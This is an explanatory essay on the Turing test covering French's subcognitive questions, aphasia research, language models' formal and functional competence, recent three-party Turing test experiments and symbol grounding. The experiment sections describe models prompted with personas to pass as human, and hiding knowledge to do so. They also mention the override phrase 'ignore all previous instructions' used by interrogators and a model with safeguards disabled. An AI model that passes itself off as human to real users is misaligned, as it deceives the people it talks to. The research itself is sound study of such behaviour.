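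French proposed small experiments for the witness to try. In one, the witness presses both palms together, folds down the two middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and tries to part each remaining pair of fingertips. The ring fingers won't separate. A person discovers this by trying it, while a machine without hands would need a detailed theory of hand muscles to predict this. French also imagined a person born with eyes on their knees. This person would have different associations with long trousers and falling off bicycles, which the interrogator could discover, even though nobody thinks that the position of the eyes matters to intelligence.

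If French is right, the test checks more than language, because typed answers would show whether the witness had grown up as a human child with a nose and hands. He used this argument against proposals to make the test harder by giving the machine a robot body. He thought that an intelligent machine probably could not be built from symbols alone, but that exchanging symbols with a machine was more than enough to test its intelligence.

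French's argument depends on the premise that a machine can't pick up these associations by reading, but people write a great deal about bread, lawns and teddy bears. Turney (2002), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, disputed the premise with a simple program that searched 350 million web pages for words that occur together. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that the program failed on even simple questions because it ignored context and how the words were related. Turney's program was therefore a weak challenge to French, but language models do take account of context and are a much stronger one. They can also learn the finger trick from French's articles, so an interrogator would now need a different trick.

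French's scoring also has a flaw. He has the interrogator choose whichever witness is closer to the average human answers, but individual people are rarely average. If one person's ratings typically differ from the average by two points out of ten, a machine that could guess the average to within one point would usually be chosen over that person. The interrogator could correct for this by also checking whether a witness's answers are too close to the average, though French doesn't suggest it.

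A conversation can therefore reveal whether a witness has lived a human life if machines without bodies keep failing the test. If they pass, it can reveal only what the witness knows about such a life.

### People who reason without language

Critics of the test also assume that language is one thing and thought another. In human adults, the evidence largely supports them.

Much of the evidence concerns the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side of the brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The network responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, understand a computer program or listen to music.

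A scan can show that a brain area has little activity during a task, but patients with brain damage provide a more direct test of whether people need language to think. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. In one task, people saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. When people worked out a rule, the language network responded less than a quarter as strongly as it did to sentences. Harder deductions produced no more activity there than easy ones.

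The researchers then tested two people with profound aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both did no better than chance on grammar tests and had great trouble with sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin", where either could have splashed the other. Yet one worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, results comparable to healthy people's scores. When asked to find the missing piece in patterns of shapes, they solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems, which put them roughly in the top 1% and 4% for their ages.

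Other patients reason less well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports on much larger groups. In one task, patients had to work out rules for sorting cards. About 70% found at least two of the six rules, but none of those with severe comprehension problems did. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar reasoned well. One interpretation is that people need the meanings of words to reason, but not grammar.

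Kean and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a large stroke often destroys not only the language network but also neighbouring areas that people need for reasoning. If so, even a few patients who reason well are more informative than the many who don't, because they show that reasoning can survive damage to the language network. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* adds two people with global aphasia, which damages both speech and comprehension. They could still judge whether an event in a picture was plausible. That is hard to explain if such judgements depend on an intact language system, although the number of patients is tiny.

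These patients all learned to think before they lost language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults don't show that language and thought develop separately in children. Kean and colleagues accept that their results don't address this. Mahowald and colleagues note that children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late, so language may help build abilities that later work without it.

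The opposite kind of patient matters more for the Turing test. People with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys general knowledge, can keep speaking while they lose track of facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. They do badly even when the questions use pictures. An interrogator who listened only for fluent speech might miss the problem, but one who asked about such facts would find it.

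Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, propose that this difference between shallow and searching conversation also exists within a healthy brain. The language network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, so it doesn't seem to check what it parses against the world. They think deeper understanding requires other brain areas, which build models of minds, objects and places. The evidence is good for reasoning about minds but weaker for objects and places. They suggest the language network may be enough for pleasantries with a receptionist. If so, small talk tests much less of a person than Turing's questions about the sonnet do.

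### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues applied the same division to language models. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", although "bedroom" is singular, and that English allows "a beautiful five days" but not "a days". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a changing situation, and understanding other people.

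They warned against inferring that a model thinks well because it uses language well. They also warned against concluding that a model which reasons badly must be a poor model of language. For example, a model's failure to multiply correctly isn't evidence that its grammar is poor.

The April 2024 revision of "Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" argues that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three digits, and its successor GPT-4 struggled with longer numbers. Models sometimes contradicted themselves, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." They also did well on some stories about a character with a false belief, but fell below chance when the story mentioned that someone had told the character the truth.

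This no longer describes the leading models. An agent that completes a day's worth of skilled programming has to reason and keep track of what it has already changed. Casto and colleagues, who include three of the original authors, now give GPT-2, an even older model, as a clear example of formal competence without much functional competence. They also concede that the boundary between the two is hard to draw for meaning, because patterns in language contain so much information about the world.

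The distinction itself has held up better. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* tracked a model during training and found that it abruptly began to produce well-formed prose after 5 to 13 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its scores on mathematics and common-sense tests didn't jump at the same point.

Mahowald and colleagues also predicted that models would need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence to use language as people do. Engineers might build these mechanisms in, or they might emerge in training. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such mechanisms in six models. They gave each model pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which of its neurons were most responsible for the difference.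 The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The most important neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average if the tasks came from the same area, and by 3.0% if they came from different areas.

Interfering with those neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same area but by only 2.5% elsewhere. Nobody had designed this specialization into the models. In GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning weren't separate from one another.

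So the forecast of separate mechanisms has held up well. Mahowald and colleagues also expected that progress would require combining language models with other models, rather than one model doing everything, and that forecast has held up less well. Their narrower claim, that word prediction alone isn't enough, is harder to judge because developers had trained all six models further to follow instructions. The tasks were also fairly easy, and the researchers kept only those that the models could mostly solve.

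When Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models still wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions about objects. An interrogator would miss the problem if they judged only style, but might notice it at once if they asked what happens to a glass on a tilting tray.

### Who fails despite being intelligent

A test by conversation can't measure the intelligence of those who can't hold a conversation. The two patients who solved the number rules would fail the Turing test immediately. French accepts that many other intelligent people would fail his strict version, including people with disabilities and people from a different culture.

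Animals also fail a test by conversation, but some seem to have at least simple concepts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing a person and could then do the same with new photographs. Chimpanzees with no language training have judged relations between relations, which is like seeing that a pair of matching cups resembles a pair of matching shoes because the items in each pair match.

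The evidence from infants is mixed. Kean and colleagues cite research in which babies too young to talk seemed to reason by elimination (if it isn't this one, it must be that one). In other studies, children as old as two and a half failed simple versions of the task, though they may have been struggling with the demands of the experiment rather than the logic.

These false negatives are a strong reason not to use the test as a scale, because a pigeon, a chimpanzee and a person with aphasia would all get the same score.

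Machines can fail for equally superficial reasons. According to The Conversation, developers often train chatbots to announce that they are AI. An interrogator can easily identify a chatbot that does this. With different instructions, the same model might do far better on the test without reasoning any better.

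## What happens when the test is run, and what do the judges respond to?

Chatbots fooled some people long before language models existed. ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning people's statements into questions. PARRY (1972) imitated a person with paranoia, and physicians who read transcripts found it difficult to tell its conversations from a person's. In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner founded a yearly contest, the Loebner Prize, in which judges at first discussed a single topic with each contestant. From 2004 they compared a program with a person. *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* (Biever, 2023) reports that the contest stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test.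 The organisers had treated Turing's forecast of a 30% error rate among judges as a pass mark. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) adds that the jury may have forgiven a foreign teenager's poor conversation.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as they could. They ran 37 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each interrogator sat at two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The games had no time limit. They kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of these games because Turing had wanted judges who weren't experts on machines. They also ran 37 games in which a man posed as a woman, because Copeland reads Turing as using those games to set the pass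 mark.

All but one of the interrogators identified the machine. If they had been guessing, the chance of a result that good would have been about one in 3.6 billion.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports very different results from 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four games as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and typically exchanged about eight messages with the witnesses before choosing.

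They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators. If they couldn't tell it from a human, their failure to spot a language model would mean little.

GPT-4.5 and Llama played some games with brief instructions and some with a persona prompt. The brief instructions said that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included recent news and practical details that the human players would know, such as, for the San Diego games, the current psychology courses. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

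| Machine | Instructions | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1 | No persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt to be the human in nearly three games out of four. Llama's overall rate was 56%, close to what guessing would produce. Interrogators spotted ELIZA most of the time, so they weren't choosing at random.

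Jones and Bergen then ran another 396 games, each lasting exactly 15 minutes, with 205 online participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona to GPT-5. It won 89 of its 150 games, or 59%. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

### Why did the results differ?

The choice of scoring rule doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4-Turbo won about 3% of its games, far below 50%, and would pass on Copeland's reading only if men posing as women fooled almost nobody. GPT-4.5 with a persona exceeds 50% and would fail on Copeland's reading only if those men won more than 73% of the time.

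More time doesn't seem to explain much either. Interrogators in San Diego's longer games exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still did no better than chance against GPT-5 and Llama. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit in a test run in Finnish. Their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though participants spent part of that time answering questions themselves. The researchers expected the machine, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a long-run success rate of two-thirds, but it does rule out anything like the near-perfect record of the interrogators in New Zealand.

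The model and its instructions probably matter most. GPT-4o is somewhat newer than GPT-4-Turbo and won only 21% of its games without a persona, so an older model without a suitable character does badly in five-minute games too. Temtsin and colleagues did give GPT-4-Turbo a character, a student at their own university, but they asked for formal language in replies of no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors and missing punctuation. Few students write like that in a chat. They also asked the model to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself because the software around it controls when its words appear. If the software added no delay, very quick answers could have exposed the machine. Jones and Bergen had their software delay each message according to its length.

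An earlier experiment also suggests that the persona mattered. In 2024 Jones and Bergen ran five-minute games with a single hidden witness and gave GPT-4 a persona much like their later one, a terse young person who used slang and made spelling mistakes. Temtsin and colleagues report that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but took real people for humans more often, 67% of the time. A judge who sees only one witness may call nearly everyone human, while a judge who sees two side by side knows that one is a machine and can more easily notice small differences between them.

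Neither team ran games with the other's prompt, so we don't know exactly how much the persona contributed to the gap between 3% and 73%. Local knowledge may have contributed too. The interrogators and human witnesses in New Zealand shared a university, and the prompt told the model only its name and city. In San Diego, undergraduates did better than online participants against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be because the undergraduates could ask about campus slang and places to have lunch. But the undergraduates were more accurate with almost every type of question, so they may just have been better interrogators.

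In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, a third group (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) had judges question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at the same time. The judges were right in every game, but they started making mistakes when the researchers switched to Llama-3-70B and disabled its safeguards. GPT-3.5-Turbo had sometimes revealed that it was the machine by apologising that it was an AI program and couldn't discuss a sensitive subject.

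Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so 73% is the result for the best combination they found. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what this would take. The researchers worked that out, so part of the credit could reasonably go to them. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so it needed no prompt.

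The Finnish researchers found a better answer to this objection. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players received and had it write its own prompt for the role. They added only that each reply should be about as long as the human's. The model still passed by their standard, so this newer model could write its own instructions for seeming human, at least with help on length.

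### What interrogators ask about

Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but interrogators in the five-minute games mostly made small talk. Jones and Bergen found that they asked about jobs, daily activities and other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including with questions about current events, in only 12%.

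Their reasons for choosing were also mostly about manner. The most common reason, given in 27% of verdicts, was the way a witness wrote, such as a typo or a phrase that sounded human. Another 23% concerned how the conversation flowed, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Many interrogators said they just had a feeling.

The most accurate interrogators tended to say something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or to try a command like "ignore all previous instructions". Few people used these tactics, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether they worked or skilled interrogators just happened to choose them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful.

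Knowing about language models didn't help the judges, and neither did age, education or frequent use of chatbots. Zhang and colleagues did find some benefit from expertise. In their tests, people read finished responses, and the 33 AI experts were better than others at recognising a machine's responses but no better at recognising a human's.

Some of the best reasons for picking a witness as human concerned what the witness didn't know. One interrogator wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Turing had expected a machine to hide its skill at arithmetic. The models in San Diego had to hide much more knowledge, because a witness who can explain tax law, Hungarian grammar and the chemistry of bleach within five minutes is probably not human.

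People also picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave like a modern chatbot. One interrogator chose it because of its sarcasm, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA's fixed rules produced replies that didn't fit the conversation, and people who expected a machine to be polite and helpful mistook these for sarcasm or rudeness.

Finnish judges made a similar mistake with casual language. In about a third of their decisions on individual questions, they relied on wording, grammar or slang. One judge preferred a reply that lacked a comma and used a colloquial form similar to "gonna". Such decisions were wrong much more often than right, which lowered the judges' overall accuracy. The model could write colloquial Finnish well enough that judges who treated slang as proof of a human would often choose the machine. Judges did better when they looked for signs of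 a personal history or for known weaknesses of language models.

### Does the win rate track intelligence?

A model's win rate can double without the model becoming more intelligent. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it. The persona changed the character it played and how it wrote, but its developers hadn't retrained it, and it could recall the same facts and solve the same problems.

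GPT-4o won 21% of games and ELIZA won 23%, although GPT-4o can write programs and summarise a contract while ELIZA matches keywords. Even GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. The test therefore misses much of the difference in ability between these machines.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint by Zhang and colleagues, reports similar results outside the three-player game. Success at imitation had very little to do with standard measures of performance. For example, a captioning model called GIT described photographs more accurately than another called BLIP, but people more often mistook BLIP's captions for a human's. In written conversations between two machines, judges took the older chatbot Blenderbot for a human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they judged real people talking to each other to be human. ChatGPT-3.5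 was a slightly worse imitator than Blenderbot.

Jones and Bergen reject the idea that the models won through simple tricks. They argue that a model might fail for a superficial reason, but to win half its games it must seem more human than half of the people it plays against. This argument has some merit, because a witness has to understand the questions, answer them sensibly and avoid contradicting itself, for 15 minutes in the longer games. Adding slang to ELIZA would hardly have been enough, and the persona helped GPT-4.5 because the model could already hold a conversation.

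But the argument shows only that a winning machine needs a certain amount of ability. Once both witnesses can chat competently, and the interrogator asks about their weekends, more ability gives the machine little advantage. The interrogator then chooses based on style, and a machine that shows too much knowledge can lose. This would explain why one model could get such different scores, and why a much more capable machine can score no better than a keyword program when its style gives it away.

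The score also depends on the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen point out that the people in their games were not told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. With those instructions, they might have matched GPT-4.5. A win rate therefore compares the machine with what those particular people wrote, and changing their instructions could change it even if the machine stayed the same.

Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. In their paper, Jones and Bergen say more precisely that it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit their idea of a machine. These ideas change. In 1950 a good sonnet would have suggested a person, but someone who has used ChatGPT may now suspect that a witness who produces one on request is a machine. A win rate from 2026 may therefore mean something different from the same win rate ten years earlier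 or later.

This is less of a problem for the weaker claim that passing is evidence of intelligence. Passing distinguishes GPT-4.5 from ELIZA, which scored far below 50% in both the short and the long games, but it isn't very strong evidence when most interrogators make small talk.

### Do people miss the clues, or are there none?

A machine can fool an interrogator in two ways. Its writing may contain no clues that distinguish it from a person's, or the interrogator may overlook or misread the clues. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) try to separate these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They call the information in the text "encoding" and the interrogator's use of it "readout".

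The study used the Strange Stories test, a set of short stories about people who lie, joke, persuade or misunderstand each other. People and language models wrote answers to questions about the stories. An interrogator then saw a story with one human answer and one machine answer, and had to identify either the human's or the machine's. More than 3,800 people served as interrogators, as did GPT-4 and GPT-5.

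To find out how much information the answers contained about who wrote them, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on measurable features of the text, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. The model distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's with 98.3% accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5%, so GPT-5 wrote more like a person, but its answers still contained plenty of clues. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's. Length mattered much less for GPT-5, and the best clues were its denser punctuation and lack of typing errors.

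To measure how well interrogators used such clues, Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ ("d prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart. It can also be worked out from the win rates in the San Diego games. Suppose each witness gives the interrogator some impression of humanness, and the interrogator picks the witness who gives the stronger impression. These impressions vary from one game to the next. The value of d′ is the gap between the average human's impression and the average machine's, measured in standard deviations, a unit for the usual amount of variation. When someone has to choose between two witnesses and has no habit of favouring one side of the screen, the formula is:

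d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. The √2 appears because the interrogator compares two impressions that both vary.

GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of its games, so interrogators were correct in 27%. A bell curve has 27% of its area below the point 0.61 standard deviations under the average, so z is −0.61. Multiplying by √2 gives a d′ of about −0.87. Interrogators were correct in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 without the persona, which gives a d′ of about +0.51. The same calculation gives about +1.0 for ELIZA.

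The negative d′ for GPT-4.5 with a persona means that interrogators noticed a difference between it and people, but took that difference as a sign that the machine was the human. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, d′ would have been close to zero. Anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. In this sense, the model was easier to tell apart from people than Llama was, although it won more often.

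Jones and Bergen consider whether a win rate of 73%, far above 50%, should count as a failure, since the test is supposed to be about machines nobody can distinguish from people. They answer that real people also differ in how human they seem, and that a machine can seem more human than most people, just as it can write better poetry than most. This is a good reason not to call 73% a failure, but it also means that a machine can score higher by doing what interrogators expect of a human, even when most humans don't do it.

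In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people's d′ against GPT-4 was 1.36 when they had to find the machine's answer and 1.10 when they had to find the human's. Against GPT-5, it fell to 0.77 and 0.27. If the researchers used the same formula, people were right roughly 80% of the time on both tasks against GPT-4, but against GPT-5 they were right about 71% of the time when finding the machine's answer and 58% when finding the human's.

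It is strange that the two versions of the task gave such different results, because with one human answer and one machine answer, identifying either also identifies the other. People evidently used the clues better when they were looking for the machine. GPT-4 had a more extreme version of this problem as the interrogator. It tended to pick the longer answer in both versions, so it did fairly well at finding the machine and much worse than chance at finding the human.

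GPT-5 was a far better interrogator than people were, with a d′ of 2.09 when it looked for the machine and 2.01 when it looked for the human. It used almost exactly the features that distinguished the machine's answers from the human's, many of which people missed. But it explained its choices less accurately than people did, because the features it mentioned only partly matched the ones that predicted its choices.

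Zhao and colleagues used single written answers, however, so nobody could ask a follow-up question. The clues might disappear in a quick chat, where people and machines both write short messages. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Jones, tested this with 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego experiment. The original interrogators had judged 55% of these pairs correctly. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI writing from how predictable the words are, judged 89% correctly. So the live conversations also contained plenty of information that distinguished people from machines.

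Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right 78% of the time, but like the human interrogators, it did worse when the machine had a persona. Its accuracy fell from 96% without a persona to 59% with one, while theirs fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero did about equally well with and without personas, but it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which Claude caught every time. GPTZero seems to recognise the writing of language models in particular, while Claude and the human interrogators look at what a witness says and how it behaves. Some of the newer detectors may also have been trained on writing by these models, which would make detection easier.

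None of this shows that the machines lacked intelligence. Dense punctuation and predictable words can reveal where a text came from, much as an accent reveals where a speaker grew up. A detector could therefore catch every machine without measuring how well any of them reasons. Nor does success against human interrogators prove that a machine and a person are the same in every respect that matters, since a program that counts commas can often tell them apart.

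### Word associations and French's prediction

French predicted that an interrogator could expose a machine through the associations people build up by living in a human body. Some of his examples are ordinary word pairs, such as bread and butter. Zhang and colleagues ran a large test of word association that bears on these examples, as one of six tasks in a study of responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems. In all, 1,916 human judges and 10 automatic ones carried out 72,191 tests.

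In the word association task, people and machines saw a word and replied with the first related word. Judges then looked at a single reply and said whether it came from a human or a machine. According to the preprint, they correctly labelled 58% of the human replies and 47% of the machine replies. The average is about 53%, barely better than guessing.

One of the machines was Word2Vec, an old and simple program that represents each word by a list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear near it in text. Judges took 42% of its replies for a human's, compared with 59% of GPT-3's replies and 58% of real human replies. GPT-3 had learnt from text alone, but its associations seemed as human to these judges as people's did.

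This is evidence against the view that a few word associations would make it obvious that a speaker has no body. French's interrogator, however, would have survey results to compare the answers with. A single reply is also very weak evidence, since both a person and a machine may well answer "dog" with "cat". If every reply were as informative as those in this study, and independent of the rest, a judge would need to combine about a thousand to be 95% sure of identifying the source.

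The automatic judges are closer to what French had in mind. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on examples of human and machine replies, and the classifiers told new replies apart far better than people did. They still did better when trained on only as many examples as the human judges had seen in a training session. So the machines' associations differed systematically from people's, as French expected, though human judges could hardly detect the difference.

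This doesn't show that the lack of a body caused the difference. A classifier would also succeed if a model repeated the same common words too often. A fairer test of French's idea would compare words for bodily experiences, such as "itch" and "stale", with words such as "treaty" and "invoice". If machines went wrong because they had never felt anything, their replies should be less humanlike for "itch" than for "invoice". The test should also use newer models and French's made-up names, since people have written about a breakfast cereal called "Flugblogs" only in discussions of his article.

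Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective for telling people from machines. They suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Finnish judges who looked for signs that a witness could see and feel its surroundings were right half the time, though they tried this in only 14 of 178 decisions.

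More specialised experience may be harder to imitate. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test with rock climbers, in which a language model got the facts right and used the slang fluently, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. Those interrogators had been frightened on a rock face, so they could compare its answers with their own experience rather than with the general idea of a human that most interrogators rely on.

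## Why might words mean nothing to a system that has only words?

The language model that failed to convince the rock climbers had been trained on plenty of text about fear but had never been afraid. Fear may be a special case, since feelings are hard to put into words. But in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that a system with only words has the same problem with every word, even "apple".

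Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up a word, finds a string of unfamiliar characters, looks those up and finds more. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a language they knew and their experience of the world. Harnad then supposed that Chinese was the learner's first language and that the dictionary had been their only source of information. He thought this version impossible, because the learner would go endlessly from one meaningless shape to another.

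Harnad thought a program that only manipulates symbols is in this second position. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how its symbols could mean something to the program itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. Harnad saw the same problem in Searle's Chinese room, but he was more hopeful than Searle that engineers could solve it.

### Learning some words without words

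Harnad's solution is that the learner gets some categories by sensing and acting. In a later example, someone is shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The castaway tries them, sometimes falls ill, and gradually learns, without being told, which colours, shapes and smells go with poison. For Harnad, having a category means being able to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eating the edible mushrooms and leaving the poisonous ones. A castaway who can do that can also name the poisonous ones, and that name is then grounded.

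The 1990 paper suggests how this might work inside the learner. When someone looks at a horse, the brain forms a kind of copy of the shape that the horse casts on the eye. The learner can use these copies to tell two horses apart, but can't identify either animal as a horse from the copies alone, because horses cast endless different shapes and mules cast similar ones. The learner also needs a detector that keeps only the features that separate horses from whatever they might be confused with. Harnad proposed that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.

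Once a learner has grounded "horse" and "stripes", the definition "a zebra is a horse with stripes" grounds "zebra" as well, so the learner could recognise a zebra at first sight.

Harnad thinks abstract words work in the same way. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, an exchange with ChatGPT that he posted online, he defines democracy as having a leader chosen by vote. The definition is crude, but anyone who understood "leader", "choose" and "vote" would begin to grasp the concept from it. He and his colleagues also invented the "peekaboo unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes without trace whenever anyone looks at it or tries to detect it with an instrument. Nobody could learn this concept from experience, yet its definition is clear. On this theory, only the words at the bottom of the chain of definitions have to be learned through the senses, so an abstract concept needs no sensory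 experience of its own.

### A dictionary of eight words

In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Blondin Massé, Chicoisne, Harnad and colleagues showed how to work out how many words must get their meaning from something other than definitions. They treated a dictionary as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs to it from every word in its definition. The dictionary below is an invented example that ignores small grammatical words such as "not" and "with".

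| Word | Definition | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| dark | not light | light |
| light | not dark | dark |
| stripes | dark on light | dark, light |
| animal | what is alive | alive |
| alive | as an animal is | animal |
| horse | animal to ride | animal, ride |
| ride | be on a horse | horse |
| zebra | horse with stripes | horse, stripes |

A learner who knows none of these words can't start. To learn "dark", the learner must already know "light", and vice versa. The graph has two more loops like this, one between "animal" and "alive" and one between "horse" and "ride". The learner has to know at least one word in each loop, and no word belongs to two loops, so the learner must learn at least three words outside the dictionary.

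Three are also enough. Suppose the learner knows "light", "alive" and "ride".

1. "Light" explains "dark", and "alive" explains "animal".
2. "Dark" and "light" explain "stripes", while "animal" and "ride" explain "horse".
3. "Horse" and "stripes" explain "zebra".

Any choice of one word from each loop works, so this dictionary has eight smallest sets. Mathematicians call each one a minimum feedback vertex set, a smallest possible set of points that includes at least one from every loop.

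Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that a learner can learn the whole dictionary exactly when the known words include one from every loop. If a loop contains no known word, each word in it depends on another unknown word in the loop, so none can be learned first. If every loop does contain a known word, a path that goes from any unknown word to an unknown word in its definition, and so on, can't circle back on itself. It must therefore end at a word whose definition the learner already understands. The learner can add that word and repeat the process until no unknown words are left.

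The researchers also repeatedly removed words that don't help to define any other, and they call what remains the kernel. In the example, "zebra" goes first, and then "stripes", which was needed only for "zebra". The other six words are the kernel. Four of them ("dark", "light", "animal" and "alive") form the core, because they depend on nothing outside their own loops. "Horse" and "ride" are satellites, because "horse" also depends on "animal". A learner who knew the whole core could work out "stripes" but not "horse", so a smallest set here needs words from both the core and the satellites.

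### What real dictionaries require

In a real dictionary the loops overlap, and one well-chosen word can break many of them. The smallest set of words that breaks every loop is very hard to find, because every known general method can take exponentially longer as the graph grows. Another team that included Harnad found it for two English dictionaries and came close for two larger ones in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014). The team left out grammatical words and used only the first meaning of each remaining word.

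| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Core | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 1,396 |

The kernel makes up 7% to 12% of each dictionary, and the smallest set only about 1.5%. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with a limited vocabulary, and their editors meant to define everything with about 2,000 common words. They didn't keep strictly to that list, but in principle a much shorter one would have been enough. Someone who knew the right 373 words could learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary by reading definitions in the right order.

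People tend to use core words most and learn them youngest, followed by satellite words and then the rest of the dictionary. This fits Harnad's picture, in which people ground some words early and build on them. The picture also suggests that these early words should name things people can see and touch, as Blondin Massé and colleagues had expected, but the evidence for that is mixed. Satellite words are more concrete than other words and include more nouns, but core words are on average about as abstract as the words outside the kernel. Core words make up between 51% and 84% of the smallest sets. The differences are modest, and many rare words have no concreteness ratings.

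So a smallest set includes words for things a parent couldn't point at. Harnad and his colleagues answer that people can learn even a word like "good" from examples of what is good and what isn't. That may be true, but the dictionaries provide no evidence for it, because the graph shows only which words a learner must already know, not how anyone learns them.

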